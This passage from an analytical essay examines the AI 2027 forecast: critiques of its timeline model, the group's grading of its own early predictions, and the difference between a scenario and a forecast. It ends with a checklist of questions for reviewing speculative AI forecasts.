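In the same month the group added a notice to its original forecast, which now states that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". One reader had already argued that this reliance on judgment was the real problem. A simple trend gives evidence independent of the forecaster's opinions, but a curve with many adjustable inputs may only express them. Lifland replied that he had tried not to choose inputs to suit his beliefs, but had probably done so to some extent. The model did change some minds. An early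 version was the main reason Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 before the story came out.

The two sides also disagreed about what to do with a weak model. titotal advised people to choose plans that would work however AI develops. The group agreed, but pointed out that someone deciding whether to spend years at law school has to assume something about AGI, even if they never write down a number. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts titotal's technical findings but defends using imperfect models. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi praised the critique and thought that publishing a detailed but wrong answer was a good way to attract such criticism.

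The exchange partly supports both positions. titotal could find the errors only because the forecasters had published their code, which they could not have done with a bare intuition. But the published model also made the intuition look more like a measurement than it was, and the errors came out only after almost a million people had visited the website.

### Grading the early predictions

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its story with events and concluded that AI was advancing at about 70–90% of the predicted pace. At 75% of the predicted pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group had correctly predicted that the automation of coding would be central in early 2026. It had put Chinese AI about six months behind American AI, but its preferred measure showed a gap of about four months.

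Other predictions failed. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the leading American companies were less secure than in the story. The group's biggest quantitative error was about how many Americans would name AI as an important problem. The group wondered whether it had picked a poor measure, since AI seemed far more prominent than a year earlier. That may be true, but forecasters can offer the same explanation for almost any failed prediction.

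The group was also grading its own predictions, and it openly removed some older ones from the comparison, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. The 70–90% figure therefore covers only the story's remaining predictions.

Three months later, after METR's report, the group calculated that AI was already speeding up research by as much as the story had predicted for five months after that. The group had earlier judged the story's pace slightly too fast and now judged it too slow, partly because of new evidence and partly because it had changed its measure.

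Such comparisons can settle little, as METR's time horizons show. The April 2026 record of 1.5 hours was close to the model's exponential curve after a year, but the 3.1 hours that Anthropic's Mythos reached in May was closer to the superexponential curve. METR's slower long-run trend would have given only about an hour, which now looks too low, but one new AI system changed which of the other two curves fitted better.

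Even if every prediction for 2025 and 2026 proved correct, that would be only limited evidence for the disputed part of the scenario, which begins when AI takes over AI research. The events predicted for those two years were the least surprising, and people who expected AGI much later could have predicted many of them too.

### Does a story have to meet a forecast's standard?

The group compared *AI 2027* to a war game about an invasion of Taiwan. Officers play such a game to learn what they have failed to prepare for, even though they don't expect the war to follow the script. By this argument, critics who attack the timeline model overlook the scenario's purpose. Lifland estimated that the model took about 5% as much effort as the story, and wished more critics had focused on the story.

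No detailed story could meet the standard for a forecast, because it is very unlikely to come true in full. If a story contains 20 events, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has about a 1% chance of coming true. A critic who shows that one event didn't happen has shown only that the future differed from the story, which is nearly always the case.

Readers tend to make the opposite mistake, because detail makes a story easier to imagine and so more believable. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although two events can't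 be more likely together than one of them alone.

*AI 2027* also went beyond a war game. Its title included a year, and Kokotajlo introduced it as a "deeply researched" forecast. His median was 2027 when the writing began. When his median moved to 2028, the group kept 2027, partly because rewriting would have taken a long time, and disclosed the change in a footnote. titotal had seen people base life decisions on the model.

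It seems fairest to judge each claim by how its author asks readers to use it. The group's claim that a superhuman coder has a 55% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 is a forecast and should pass every check that applies to forecasts. The story's account of how a government responds to a stolen AI model has no probability attached, so it only needs to be plausible and consistent with the rest of the story. The title should also be judged as a forecast, since many people will remember only the year.

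### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer could put these questions to any speculative forecast:

- **What would settle it, and what does it assume?** "AGI 2027" had no definition, and the AI Futures Project's dates didn't make clear whether they allowed for a deliberate slowdown.
- **Is the date the most likely year or the median?** Newspapers compared one with the other and reported the difference as a change of mind.
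- **Do the numbers fit together?** AI researchers gave dates 69 years apart for nearly the same event.
- **Which input moves the date most, and did the forecaster vary it?** The *AI 2027* model used the same 10% reduction in every simulation.
- **Does the method reproduce the past?** A backcast would have revealed the programming error before publication.
- **Did the calculation produce the graphs?** The best-known graph of *AI 2027*'s time horizons came from outside the model.
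- **What result in the next year would change the forecast, and by how much?** The AI Futures Project later dropped some of its early predictions from its grading.
- **Could the forecasters be agreeing for the wrong reason?** Under reciprocal scoring, copying the superforecasters' 2.3% would have earned the best reward for one of the worst forecasts.
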